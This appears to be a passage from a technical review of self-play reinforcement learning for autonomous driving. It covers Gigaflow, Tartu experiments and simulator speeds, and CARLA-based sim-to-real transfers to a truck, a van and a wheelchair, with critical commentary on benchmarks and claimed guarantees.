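The policy gets the positions, speeds and sizes of the 20 nearest road users within 200 m. This is a privileged observation because Gigaflow doesn't model occlusion, so the policy gets this data even for road users that a parked van would hide.

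### Speed, cost and results

On one computer with eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors, Gigaflow simulates and learns from 4.4 billion agent steps an hour. That is 7.2 million km, or 42 years, of driving. After each batch, the program estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. It then skips training on the roughly 80% of steps where the difference was tiny, because they add little to learning. This raised the rate from 530,000 to 1.2 million agent steps a second.

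A full training run takes just under ten days and 1,900 GPU-hours, and covers a trillion agent steps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million km at public cloud prices, so the 1.6 billion km cost less than $8,000. They needed no recordings, but this figure excludes human work. People made the CARLA maps by hand and designed the nine reward terms. The developers also trained many policies to a high standard just to find bugs, and watched videos of crashes to separate the policy's mistakes from programming errors. Some off-road events came from gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide.

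CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of a route the car completes by a penalty factor that falls with each infraction. Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes. The best earlier system, a hand-designed expert that also received privileged observations, scored 90, 92 and 83 in the same set-up. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives in four cities, Gigaflow scored 93.8 against 92.2 for the best earlier method.

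In Waymax, the Gigaflow policy had a collision in 0.43% of 44,097 scenes and left the road in another 0.43%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all 187 collisions and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a rule-driven car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with two road users already overlapping. The developers were judging their own policy, but they published the videos.

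All of these tests took place in simulation. nuPlan and Waymax take their maps and starting positions from real recordings, which include some real sensor errors, such as missing traffic-light states. But their other cars follow versions of the intelligent driver model, which reacts faster and more predictably than people do. Gigaflow trained on variants of the maps used in the CARLA routes, so those routes test the policy with new traffic and a new motion model but not on new streets.

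In self-play, Gigaflow's policy drove over 3 million km between incidents in a modified version of the training simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. But in the Gigaflow test, every road user was a copy of the same policy with settings chosen for safety, and the developers had removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion. The result shows that the policy can drive safely among its own copies, while the US crash rate comes from people driving among other human drivers.

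Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that researchers cannot make claims about how self-play policies behave in the physical world until they have applied sim-to-real transfer techniques.

### Impossible curves in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues built on PufferDrive, an open-source kinematic simulator written in C for speed. They trained the policy on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, so that it could practise on the streets where it would later drive. Each episode has 32 road users in a 200 by 200 m area, along with parked cars and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. The rewards and their random weights are largely the same as Gigaflow's.

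In early experiments, the cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage. PufferDrive's policy chooses a steering angle directly, and nothing in the equations stops it from choosing a large one at high speed. On a real road, the tyres can accelerate the car by at most about $\mu g$, the friction coefficient times gravity, in any direction. A car going round a circle of radius $r$ has a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$, so the tightest curve it can hold is

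$$r_{\min}=\frac{v^{2}}{\mu g}$$

At 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a friction coefficient of 0.8, this gives $225/7.85$, or about 29 m. If the car also brakes at 4 m/s², the tyres have about 6.8 m/s² left for turning, and the minimum radius increases to about 33 m.

The largest steering angle in the Tartu set-up is 38 degrees. At that angle, a car with axles 2.8 m apart would circle with a radius of less than 4 m in the bicycle model, even at 15 m/s. Its sideways acceleration would then be about six times that of gravity. At that speed, the tyres would have enough grip only for the two smallest non-zero angles, 2 and 5 degrees.

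A policy benefits from such turns because it reaches the next waypoint sooner if it doesn't slow down for bends, but a real car would slide off the road. Sisask and colleagues therefore added a friction limit. When an action would require an acceleration above $\mu g$, the simulator reduces the acceleration and the car takes a wider turn. In the example above, the limit increases the turn radius at a steering angle of 10 degrees from 16 m to 29 m. Gigaflow did not have this problem because its acceleration limit of 4 m/s² already restricts a car at 15 m/s to curves with a radius of at least 56 m.

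The simulator draws each vehicle's friction coefficient from the range 0.7 to 1.3. This range doesn't cover ice or packed snow, which a car in Estonia will encounter in winter.

The policy doesn't observe its friction coefficient or two other random factors, which make its steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than commanded. Policies trained without these two factors steered too much or too little in CARLA, where vehicles respond to commands in a more complicated way, and made no meaningful progress. A policy trained only on cars with exactly the same response has no need to check whether a turn is going as planned. This is a clear case of policy bias, since retraining with varied steering and acceleration largely removed the problem. But CARLA is also a simulator, and a variation of 10% might not be enough for a real car.

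Gigaflow also varies how the vehicle responds to controls, but it gives the policy the parameter values. Hiding them is closer to reality, because nobody can give the policy exact values for a real car. Of the two networks trained in Tartu, one has a memory and could in principle infer the values. The other, a Transformer, receives only the current observation, so it has to act in a way that works across the range of possible values.

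### Red lights, stop signs and giving way

The network with a memory, which Sisask and colleagues call Deep Sets, and the Transformer both scored far below Gigaflow in CARLA but came closer in Waymax. The Waymax score in the table, devised by Gigaflow's developers, combines distance driven with the share of scenes with no collisions or off-road driving.

| Benchmark | Best earlier method | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
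|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 testing routes | 90 | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax | at most 94.3 | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

The Transformer rarely hit other vehicles in CARLA, and its collision rate was broadly similar to Gigaflow's, but it lost many points at traffic lights. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of its red-light violations and estimate that about 84% occurred because the two simulators define a violation differently. In their simulator, where the policy learned to drive, a car breaks the rule if it touches the stop line while the light is red. In CARLA, a car that has already crossed the line still commits a violation if it hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

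In the other 16% or so (about 18 cases), the policy exploited a loophole. The simulated stop line covers only the lane leading into the junction, so a car can move into the oncoming lane, drive around the line and cross the junction on red without a penalty.

The reward discourages driving against the traffic, but not enough. With the weights used for testing, an agent loses 1 point for crossing a red stop line. It loses about 0.025 points for each tenth of a second it faces the wrong way, so the penalty for two seconds in the oncoming lane is at most half a point. On a real road, this manoeuvre would be much more dangerous than running the light, because it adds the risk of a head-on collision. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction itself while the light is red.

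The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are far more common in the city. Since a car at a give-way sign shouldn't stop unless somebody is coming, Sisask and colleagues didn't penalise crossing the line at either kind of sign. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. So most of these violations were what one would expect from a driver who treats every stop sign as a give-way sign.

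The policy had not learned to obey give-way lines either. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenarios on the Tartu map in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. A line on the side road required the car there to give way. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenarios the car on the main road gave way instead. When the researchers hid the line from the policy and ran the scenarios again, the outcome changed in only one.

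The two cars had evidently found some other way to decide which goes first, which works as long as both run the same policy. But a human driver on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait, and might not brake if it pulls out. A test that counts only collisions between copies of the policy would not detect this risk.

The policy had mixed results at pedestrian crossings. When somebody was waiting at the kerb, it stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, passed behind them in 71% and passed in front of them in 15%. The simulated pedestrians follow fixed paths and never hesitate or turn back, so passing close behind one is safer in the simulator than on a street.

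### Scale or reward design?

Gigaflow's policy trained on 9,500 years of driving experience, far more than the Tartu policies did. Each Tartu policy trained for eight to ten days on a single Nvidia B200 processor. In that time, the Deep Sets network collected 630 years of experience and the larger, slower Transformer collected 57. Gigaflow's network is also about ten times as large, although network size made little difference in early experiments in Tartu.

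Some skills appear late in training. In one of Gigaflow's tests, an accident forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 5 billion agent steps, or about 48 years of driving, cars in the leftmost lane usually failed to merge. After 95 years they sometimes merged, and after 950 years all the cars got through reliably. If the Tartu policies learned at a similar rate, neither was trained long enough to handle the hardest of these merges.

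Lack of practice is a plausible cause of many failures in Waymax, where the Transformer collided in 2.2% of scenes. In 45% of the 56 failures that Sisask and colleagues examined there, the car misjudged its clearance, for example by driving too close to the road edge or leaving too little room beside another vehicle. The reward already penalises hitting things, so it has no obvious gap. But the amount of experience isn't the only factor, since the Deep Sets network had eleven times as much as the Transformer and collided about twice as often.

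In CARLA, reward design explains more of the Transformer's low scores. On the Leaderboard testing routes, it completed 84% of the distance on average, so without infractions it would have scored about 84 instead of 29. Its most frequent infractions were at red lights and stop signs. More training would not teach it to stop at a sign that doesn't affect its reward, and could even make it use the loophole at red lights more often.

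This explanation doesn't easily fit Gigaflow, whose policy almost never ran red lights even though its reward for them seems to be nearly the same. Sisask and colleagues don't know why. Gigaflow trained on CARLA's own junctions, which may have helped. Its stop-sign reward is also unclear, because the paper's main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs but the formula covers only red lights. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to close the loophole and retrain the Tartu policy without changing anything else. For now, the evidence suggests that the Transformer lost most of its CARLA points because of missing or badly defined rules, and that more practice would mainly help with clearances and difficult merges.

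### Making self-play more human-like

Some rules are hard to express as a reward. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way properly at a line, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers instead.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, did this with 30 minutes of recordings. They object that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms, and they use only three outcomes: 1 point for reaching the destination, minus 1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Before self-play begins, they train a simple imitation policy $\tau$ on the human recordings. The self-play policy $\pi_\theta$ then minimises

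$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the usual objective of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Gigaflow and the Tartu study also use. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the action probabilities of the two policies differ for an observation $o$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. If the imitation policy would brake with a probability of 90% and the self-play policy with a probability of 80%, the difference is 0.04. If the self-play probability were 10%, the difference would be 1.76. The objective therefore barely penalises small deviations but discourages behaviour that people would rarely choose.

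Training in PufferDrive covered 20 billion agent steps and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. Cornelisse and colleagues then tested the policy among replayed human drivers. A policy trained by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human data to the training reduced the rate to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for an imitation policy trained on 52 days of recordings. The policy trained by self-play alone drove through narrow gaps, while the one trained with human data waited for others to pass.

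Despite the improvement, the share of drives completed without any incident stayed at about 97%, because the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The replayed drivers can't react to the policy, so the test can measure whether the policy fits in with what people did, but not how they would respond to it. The 30 minutes consist of only about 200 nine-second recordings, which may contain few examples of any particular rule.

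*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger model of human driving as the reference. This reference model was trained on the full Waymo collection and receives the whole scene as input, while each self-play driver receives only its surroundings. On a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, plain self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. SPACeR's policy is about 50 times smaller than that imitation model and ran nearly ten times as many scenes per second. Training took one to two days on a single A100.

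The resemblance test also has flaws. A policy can lose points for a sensible decision. Chang and colleagues show a case where the recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated one drove straight on without touching the kerb, but still lost points for road-keeping. A high score doesn't guarantee safe driving either, because if sensor noise makes two recorded cars appear to collide, the test rewards a policy for repeating the collision.

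### Faster simulators and the first real vehicles

Simulators have continued to get faster. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) present a simulator from Applied Intuition and compare it with earlier ones. They measured most of the speeds in the table themselves but used the developers' figures for Waymax and Gigaflow.

| Simulator | Agent steps per second, one consumer GPU | One server GPU | Eight server GPUs |
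|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive | 11,000 | 22,000 | – |
| Waymax | – | 319,000 | – |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | 745,000 | – |
| Gigaflow | – | – | 530,000 |
| TerraZero | 560,000 | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gigaflow. The 530,000 figure matches its rate before the developers began discarding unhelpful steps, which raised it to 1.2 million. One Gigaflow step also covers 0.3 seconds of driving, three times as much as a PufferDrive step in the Tartu researchers' setup. GPUDrive's developers reported about a million steps a second under heavy batching, far more than Wu and colleagues measured in what they consider a realistic configuration. Speeds in practice can also be well below benchmark figures. The Deep Sets network's 630 years of driving correspond to roughly 230,000 to 290,000 steps a second, and the Transformer's 57 years to about a tenth of that.

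TerraZero uses some of this speed to add real street maps from Waymo and nuPlan, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians, all of which Gigaflow leaves out. Gigaflow moves every road user with the same bicycle model, so even a pedestrian turns like a very small car. TerraZero gives pedestrians their own motion model, and its lorry model goes beyond pure kinematics by including sideways tyre forces. *SHRED* (2026) likewise gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate motion models, and separate rewards as well.

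Xiaomi has taken self-play closer to real-world use. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from its electric-car division, describes a policy called DriveRL, which trained in scenes from nuPlan for about 21 hours on 96 GPUs. This amounts to roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, close to Gigaflow's 1,900. DriveRL moves its car with a kinematic bicycle model and normally trains among replayed and rule-driven traffic. In a second configuration, the policy also controls some of the surrounding cars. Xiaomi uses this self-play version for real-world deployment because, its engineers explain, replayed and rule-driven cars don't respond to the policy's car the way real drivers do.

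Self-play helped DriveRL only slightly on nuPlan. Xiaomi's engineers say this is because nuPlan's background cars follow the intelligent driver model, so the benchmark doesn't reward more natural interaction. If they are right, nuPlan scores are weak evidence of how well any self-play policy, including Gigaflow's, would interact with human drivers.

The American company PlusAI uses self-play for lorries. In its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated drivers learn by interacting with one another, then create difficult merges and cut-ins for training the company's driving system. Engineers can make the traffic harder, for instance by making 60% of the simulated drivers change lanes at once. The driving system also learns from over 7 million miles of expert human driving, and a separate safety layer checks each planned path for collisions before the lorry follows it. PlusAI describes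 the system's safety as "now moving beyond human capability" but gives no road-test figures to support this. Even with such figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of self-play on safety from that of the human data or the safety layer.

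## CARLA: policies trained in a game engine and driven on real vehicles

The open-source simulator CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. The main reason to use a game engine is to produce camera images, although Gigaflow's policy scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on CARLA's routes without using a camera. Since 2018, researchers have trained policies in CARLA and used them to drive real vehicles, usually converting the images into something simpler before the policy received them.

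### How CARLA draws an image and moves a car

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) split the CARLA simulator into two programs. The server holds the simulated town, calculates all movement and draws the images. The client, written in Python, sends the car's steering, throttle and brake commands and receives sensor readings.

Every building, tree and car is a mesh of small flat triangles. Each surface has a material, which determines how it reflects light. To draw a frame, the engine projects the triangles onto the camera's grid of pixels. A point that is $Z$ metres ahead of the camera and $X$ metres to its right lands in column

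$$u=u_0+f\,\frac{X}{Z},\qquad f=\frac{W}{2\tan(\text{FOV}/2)}$$

where $W$ is the width of the image in pixels, $u_0$ is its middle column and FOV is the camera's angle of view. If several surfaces land on the same pixel, the engine keeps the nearest one. It then works out the pixel's colour from the material, the sun, the shadows and the weather.

The move to Unreal Engine 5 made CARLA's images more detailed. According to MattRoweEAIF's *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (2024), the engine varies the number of triangles with viewing distance and models how light bounces between surfaces.

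CARLA computes vehicle motion with a general-purpose physics engine, which turns the throttle command into wheel torque, calculates the tyre and suspension forces, and moves the car's body accordingly. A CARLA car can therefore skid in a fast bend or dip its nose under braking, which the kinematic bicycle model cannot reproduce. But it skids like a particular real car only if someone has entered that car's mass, tyre grip and suspension stiffness.

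The other road users follow scripts. In the first version, cars kept to their lanes, obeyed traffic lights and speed limits, and tried to avoid collisions. Pedestrians wandered using a map that favoured pavements and crossings over the open road, though they could cross anywhere. If a car hit a pedestrian, CARLA deleted the pedestrian and soon added another elsewhere. Developers who want a specific situation usually have to program it. *CARJAN* (2025) describes this work as code-intensive and error-prone, because a small scripting mistake can end the simulation without a clear error message.

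### Speed, hardware and the work of building a town

The current release, CARLA 1.0, runs on Unreal Engine 5.8. CARLA's website lists 15 maps, 26 vehicles and 37 pedestrians, along with cameras that trace light through models of real lenses. The boundary between CARLA and data-driven simulators has also become less clear. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) describes new features that include scenes learned from real sensor recordings and a generative model that restyles CARLA's images from a text prompt.

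CARLA's developers measured a peak of 24 to 25 frames per second in internal tests of version 0.10.0, released in December 2024. They recommended a graphics processor with at least 16 GB of memory. If each frame covers 0.05 seconds, 25 frames per second is only 1.25 times as fast as real time. With 80 other road users, that rate gives about 2,000 agent steps per second, compared with TerraZero's 560,000 on a consumer processor, though TerraZero draws no camera images. Version 1.0 may be faster. Speed also depends on the sensors, and the script in CARLA's *Benchmarking Performance* lets users measure it with setups ranging from one 300-by-200-pixel camera to a lidar with a million points.

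This speed limits how much a policy can practise. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stopped their reinforcement learning after 10 million steps, or roughly 12 days of driving, because continuing the simulation would have taken too much computation. Researchers in the field then commonly trained for hundreds of millions of steps.

Instead of using recordings, Dosovitskiy and colleagues employed a team of artists to model CARLA's 40 buildings, 16 vehicles and 50 pedestrians. To make a town, the developers laid out the roads and pavements, placed the houses, plants and traffic signs by hand, and marked where cars and pedestrians could appear. The first two towns had 2.9 km and 1.4 km of drivable road.

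Moving to a new engine can mean redoing much of this work. CARLA 0.10.0 came with one remodelled town, a mine and 11 remodelled vehicles. It lacked the other towns, and its weather was fixed to clear daylight. Version 1.0 has restored the towns.

CARLA now automates some of this work. It can convert road networks from OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, and a tool announced with version 0.9.16 fills in missing buildings from templates. A town made this way has a real place's street plan but may not have its façades, trees or road markings.

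### Why a policy trained on these images fails on real ones

Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* that the pixels a camera policy learns from depend on the layout of the scene, its materials and lighting, and the camera itself. Only the layout should affect how the car drives, but training does not separate it from the other factors.

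The first version of CARLA had only 40 building models, so the same façades kept recurring during training. A policy could learn to turn at a particular wall instead of at the junction. The lighting also varied little, because CARLA offered 18 combinations of weather and sun. On a real road, a low sun can shine straight into the lens, or a tree can cast a shadow that looks like the edge of a lane.

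The camera's angle of view changes how large objects appear. Suppose a policy trains with a 90-degree camera and then drives with a 110-degree one. By the formula above, $f$ falls by 30%. A car 20 m ahead now looks as small as one 28.6 m ahead did in training, so the policy may brake too late.

Perfect images would not correct CARLA's errors in traffic behavior and vehicle response. Real drivers do not follow its traffic script, and a real car responds differently from the simulated one to the same command. CARLA's throttle command, for example, is a fraction of full throttle, and the same fraction accelerates a loaded van much less than a small car.

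Unreal Engine's *UE5 is becoming the platform of choice for robotics simulation* claims that the closer synthetic images come to photographs, the less extra work a model needs before it can handle reality. That seems plausible for texture and lighting, but the article's publisher sells the engine. Müller and colleagues noted in 2018 that direct transfer had remained difficult even from high-fidelity simulation. They took the opposite approach and removed the appearance altogether.

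### Early transfers: segmentation, translation and randomised images

Müller and colleagues divided the driving task into three parts. A neural network first labels each pixel of the camera image as "road" or "not road" (segmentation). The policy receives only this two-colour image and outputs the directions to two points on its intended path, 5 m and 20 m ahead. A conventional controller then steers towards the nearer point and adjusts the throttle to hold a target speed. The policy therefore never receives textures or shadows and does not have to learn how a particular car responds to steering commands.

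The segmentation network was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled photographs of real streets. Müller and colleagues ran this network on CARLA's images and trained the policy on its imperfect output, rather than on the perfect segmentation CARLA provides. The policy was therefore trained with the kind of mistakes it would encounter on the road.

The policy learned to copy a program that had access to the exact map and drove around one CARLA town for 28 hours. The town had no other cars or pedestrians. The researchers disturbed the steering in about a fifth of the data so that the recordings also showed how to recover from a mistake.

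They then put the policy on a one-fifth-scale robotic truck without further training. It drove on clear, wet and snowy roads, in sunshine and at dusk, on two continents. A person chose the turns with a switch on the remote control. In tests inside CARLA, the segmentation-based design also did far better than policies that turned raw images into steering commands. This was a strong result for road following, but the policy had never had to give way to other road users.

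Also in 2018, Bewley and colleagues at Wayve, a British self-driving company, trained image-translation networks to convert images between the simulated and real styles, while a policy learned to steer from the simulated drives. This requires photographs of real roads, but nobody has to label them or record how a human steered. The policy followed its lane on real rural and urban roads in a full-size vehicle. One risk is that a translation network may change an image's content along with its style, for example by shifting the edge of a lane.

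Osiński and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning in CARLA and drove a full-size car with it in 2020. They used domain randomisation to vary the look of the simulated images, and gave the policy both the camera image and a segmented version of it. As in the truck experiment, they used labelled real images only to train the segmentation network. The policy transferred to the real car, but because it relied on both randomised images and segmentation, the result does not show that randomised images alone would have been enough.

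### Sim2Real-AD: from CARLA to a full-size van

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, transferred a CARLA policy to a full-size electric van, a Ford E-Transit. The policy, DriveVLM-RL, learned by reinforcement learning with a reward that came partly from vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images and text. One of them compares the scene with phrases such as "clear road" and "collision". When a detector finds a hazard, a larger model also assesses the danger from several frames. Both models are used only during training, so the policy that drives the van is a small network.

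In CARLA, this policy receives a bird's-eye view, a map of 192 by 192 cells with 14 layers for the road, vehicles, pedestrians and other features. The map is a privileged observation because it is exact and covers all sides of the car. On the van, the first of the system's four modules has to build the same kind of map from a single front camera.

**Observation bridge.** A segmentation network labels the camera image. Huang and colleagues used one that others had trained on Cityscapes and did not adapt it. The module then projects the labels onto the ground as if the road were perfectly flat. For a camera at height $h$, a pixel that lies at an angle $\theta$ below the horizon shows a piece of road at the distance

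$$d=\frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

The van's camera is 1.7 m above the road, so a point 20 m ahead lies 4.9 degrees below the horizon. If the van's nose dips or rises by one degree, the calculated distance changes to about 25 m or 17 m, respectively. At 5 m, the same tilt causes an error of only about 30 cm.

Huang and colleagues compared this reconstructed map with the exact one in 200 CARLA frames. The overlap for road (the area both maps marked as road divided by the area either did) was 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. The reconstructed map marked 51% of its cells as road, compared with 31% in the exact map. For lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, the overlap was below 0.01. A vehicle can still appear near its true position, but the policy receives much poorer information than it did in its original training.

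**Action mapping.** The policy outputs a path curvature $\kappa$ and a desired speed instead of steering and throttle commands. The steering angle is $\delta=\arctan(L\kappa)$, as in Gigaflow. A controller adjusts the throttle and brakes to reach the desired speed.

This matters because the two vehicles steer differently. CARLA's default car has a wheelbase of $L=2.875$ m and a maximum steering angle of 70 degrees, while the van has $L=3.67$ m and a maximum of 38.5 degrees. To follow a circle of 20 m radius, the car needs 8.2 degrees, or about 12% of its maximum. The same 12% command would turn the van's wheels by 4.5 degrees and send it round a circle of about 47 m radius. With the new output, the van's own controller sets the correct angle of 10.4 degrees. However, the simulated car can follow a curve with a radius of about 1 m, whereas the bicycle model gives the van a minimum of 4.6 m,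 so a policy that relies on tighter turns than this in CARLA will still fail on the van.

The policy trains in two phases because changing the actions and the maps at the same time had made training unstable. It first trains with the new actions and the exact map for about 1.1 million steps. It then trains for another 500,000 steps with maps that the observation bridge makes from CARLA's camera images. At 20 steps per second, the full run covers about 22 hours of driving.

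The deployment module, the last in the pipeline, runs all the computation on the van 20 times a second. Each run takes 27 of the available 50 milliseconds on one graphics processor. The route consists of 47 GPS points recorded in a single drive. Measuring the camera and tuning the speed controller takes about 30 minutes, and recording the route takes another five. A separate safety layer limits the van to 15 km/h and brakes in an emergency.

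### The bound on the gap

Huang and colleagues also offer what they call a transfer guarantee. In terms of the gap $G$, the difference between the policy's expected return in simulation and on the road, it is

$$G\le\frac{L_rL_\pi\,\epsilon_{\text{seg}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{L_r\,v_{\max}^{2}\,T^{2}\,\epsilon_{\text{pid}}}{2(1-\gamma)}+\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}$$

In the first term, $\epsilon_{\text{seg}}$ is the average difference between the maps made from simulated and real images of the same scene, $L_\pi$ is the policy's sensitivity to such a difference, and $L_r$ is the reward's sensitivity to a change in the car's state. In the second, $\epsilon_{\text{pid}}$ is the largest error in the curvature the van follows, $v_{\max}$ is the top speed and $T$ is the length of the drive. In the third, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. Here $\delta$, used earlier for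 a steering angle, is the distance between the distributions of maps in the second training phase and on the road, ranging from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

The second term assumes that a steering error is always in the same direction and that the policy never corrects it. At 15 km/h, a curvature error of 0.001 per metre would take the van 87 cm off its path in 10 seconds. A policy that responds to the road ahead should steer back long before that, so this term is too pessimistic.

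The third term is a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues trained with $\gamma=0.98$, which makes the term $5{,}000\,R_{\max}\delta$. But the return lies between $-50R_{\max}$ and $50R_{\max}$, so the gap cannot exceed $100R_{\max}$, and the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below 0.02. Since $\delta$ compares exact maps, small but systematic differences in the cells can bring it close to 1, as with the exact states in the simulation lemma. Huang and colleagues do not estimate $\delta$ for the van. They write that a longer second phase would reduce it, but $\delta$ depends on the images and on where the car drives, so more training with the same images changes it only if the policy starts driving somewhere else.

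The proof also assumes that the reward changes smoothly with the car's state, but a collision penalty changes abruptly, because one centimetre can separate a near miss from a crash. The bound has no term for other road users, so it cannot cover drivers who behave differently from CARLA's. Its terms are a reasonable list of things to improve in the perception and the controls, but the bound does not guarantee that the van will drive as well as the simulated car.

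### What the van did

Before the road tests, Huang and colleagues measured how their modules affected the policy's performance in CARLA. On ten routes in the town where it had trained, the original policy completed 57% of drives successfully. The success rate fell to 37% with the new actions, and to 27% (8 of 30 drives) when the reconstructed map was added too. Of the other 22 drives, nine ended in a collision and 13 ended when the policy ran a red light.

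The original policy still completed 20% of drives, equivalent to 6 in 30, when given the reconstructed map without retraining. With so few drives, the difference between 8 and 6 could easily be chance. In four other CARLA towns, both the original and the adapted policy succeeded in at most 10% of drives. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training in a single town.

The road tests took place on two streets in Madison on 23 December 2025. Huang and colleagues tested two policies, with 20 trials each in three situations. The second policy, VLM-RL, used the same four modules but was trained with a simpler reward, without the larger model used to assess hazards.

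| Situation | DriveVLM-RL, successes | VLM-RL, successes |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stop sign, in some cases with a pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to take over in 4 trials with DriveVLM-RL and in 16 with VLM-RL. Chance could explain the difference in car-following but is unlikely to explain the other two. Huang and colleagues attribute those two to the reward, which is plausible. However, they transferred only one training run of each policy, and two runs with the same reward can also produce policies of different quality.

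In these trials, a policy that had never trained on a real road drove a full-size van. Huang and colleagues describe the trials as a proof of concept. With 20 trials, a 75% success rate is compatible with a true rate between about 53% and 89%. The van mostly moved at 1 to 3 m/s, roughly between a walk and a jog. Its map covered only 20 by 20 m, and a car at 50 km/h needs 16 m for braking alone. There were no traffic lights, so the trials did not test for running red lights, the most common failure in CARLA.

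The results cannot give a value for $G$ either, because nobody ran the same three situations in the simulator. The policy's scores on the road (75 to 90%) and in CARLA (27%) are not directly comparable, because the CARLA routes were up to 3 km long and had dense traffic.

It is also unclear how much of the braking came from the policy. In the published pseudocode, the safety layer brakes fully if an obstacle comes within a set distance, and Huang and colleagues do not report how often it did so. They also replayed recorded camera images through the policy without moving the van. In frames with a hazard at the stop sign, the policy's desired speed fell from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h on average. Both speeds are far above the 15 km/h limit, so such commands would not have slowed the van. In the live trials, the policy may have reacted more strongly as the van got closer. The safety layer can't be the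 whole explanation, since VLM-RL had the same one and usually failed.

### A wheelchair in a copied corridor

In a smaller experiment from Saitama University in Japan, Amano and Azumi trained a policy to drive an electric wheelchair using ordinary colour images (*Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, 2026). They trained it in AWSIM, a simulator built with the Unity game engine. The wheelchair steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds.

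They began by tuning the simulator's physics. They drove the real wheelchair through several manoeuvres, replayed the same commands in AWSIM, and used an optimisation program to try 500 combinations of friction, damping and control settings. On a figure-of-eight course not used for tuning, the average distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 85 cm to 11 cm.

This improvement may be overstated. Amano and Azumi calculated the real path from wheel rotation, which does not register sideways sliding, and the optimisation raised the rear wheels' resistance to sliding from 1 to almost 35. The tuned simulator may therefore match a calculation that leaves out sliding better than it matches the wheelchair's true path.

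For the driving test, the researchers scanned a university corridor with lidar and rebuilt it by hand from simple blocks. The policy trained in this simulated corridor for 200,000 steps, or about five and a half hours at ten steps a second. It had to reach a blue square 4.5 m ahead without hitting a cardboard box. During training, the simulator varied the starting position, the box's position, and the brightness, contrast and colour of the images.

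In the real corridor, the wheelchair avoided the box in every trial, at up to 0.3 m/s, but Amano and Azumi do not give the number of trials. The wheelchair strayed further to the side on its way to the goal than it had in the simulator, but it only had to come within 1 m of the goal. Nothing else in the corridor moved. Amano and Azumi didn't test a policy trained without the tuned physics or one trained without the varied images, so we can't tell which of the two mattered.

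### How much the simulator contributed

In both the truck and van experiments, the ability to recognise a real road came from Cityscapes, a dataset of hand-labelled real photographs, not from CARLA. Huang and colleagues write that they used no real-world training data, which is true of the policy but not of the whole system.

CARLA's graphics made little difference to the input of the van's policy. In the first phase, which made up more than two-thirds of the training, the input included exact maps but no camera images. In the second phase, the observation bridge reduced CARLA's detailed streets to coarse patches of road and objects, so better textures could have changed the input only where they changed the segmentation. The graphics also affected the reward, because the vision-language models judged the scene from CARLA's camera images in both phases. Huang and colleagues did not test whether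 more realistic images would have led to a better reward.

The policies did practise driving in the simulator. A policy has to learn how to get back to the middle of its lane and what happens if it doesn't slow down, and it can't learn that from photographs. The two van policies used the same road-recognition network and the same controls, but they drove very differently after different training in CARLA. So what a policy learns in a simulator can carry over to a real vehicle, provided that its inputs and outputs mean the same thing in both.

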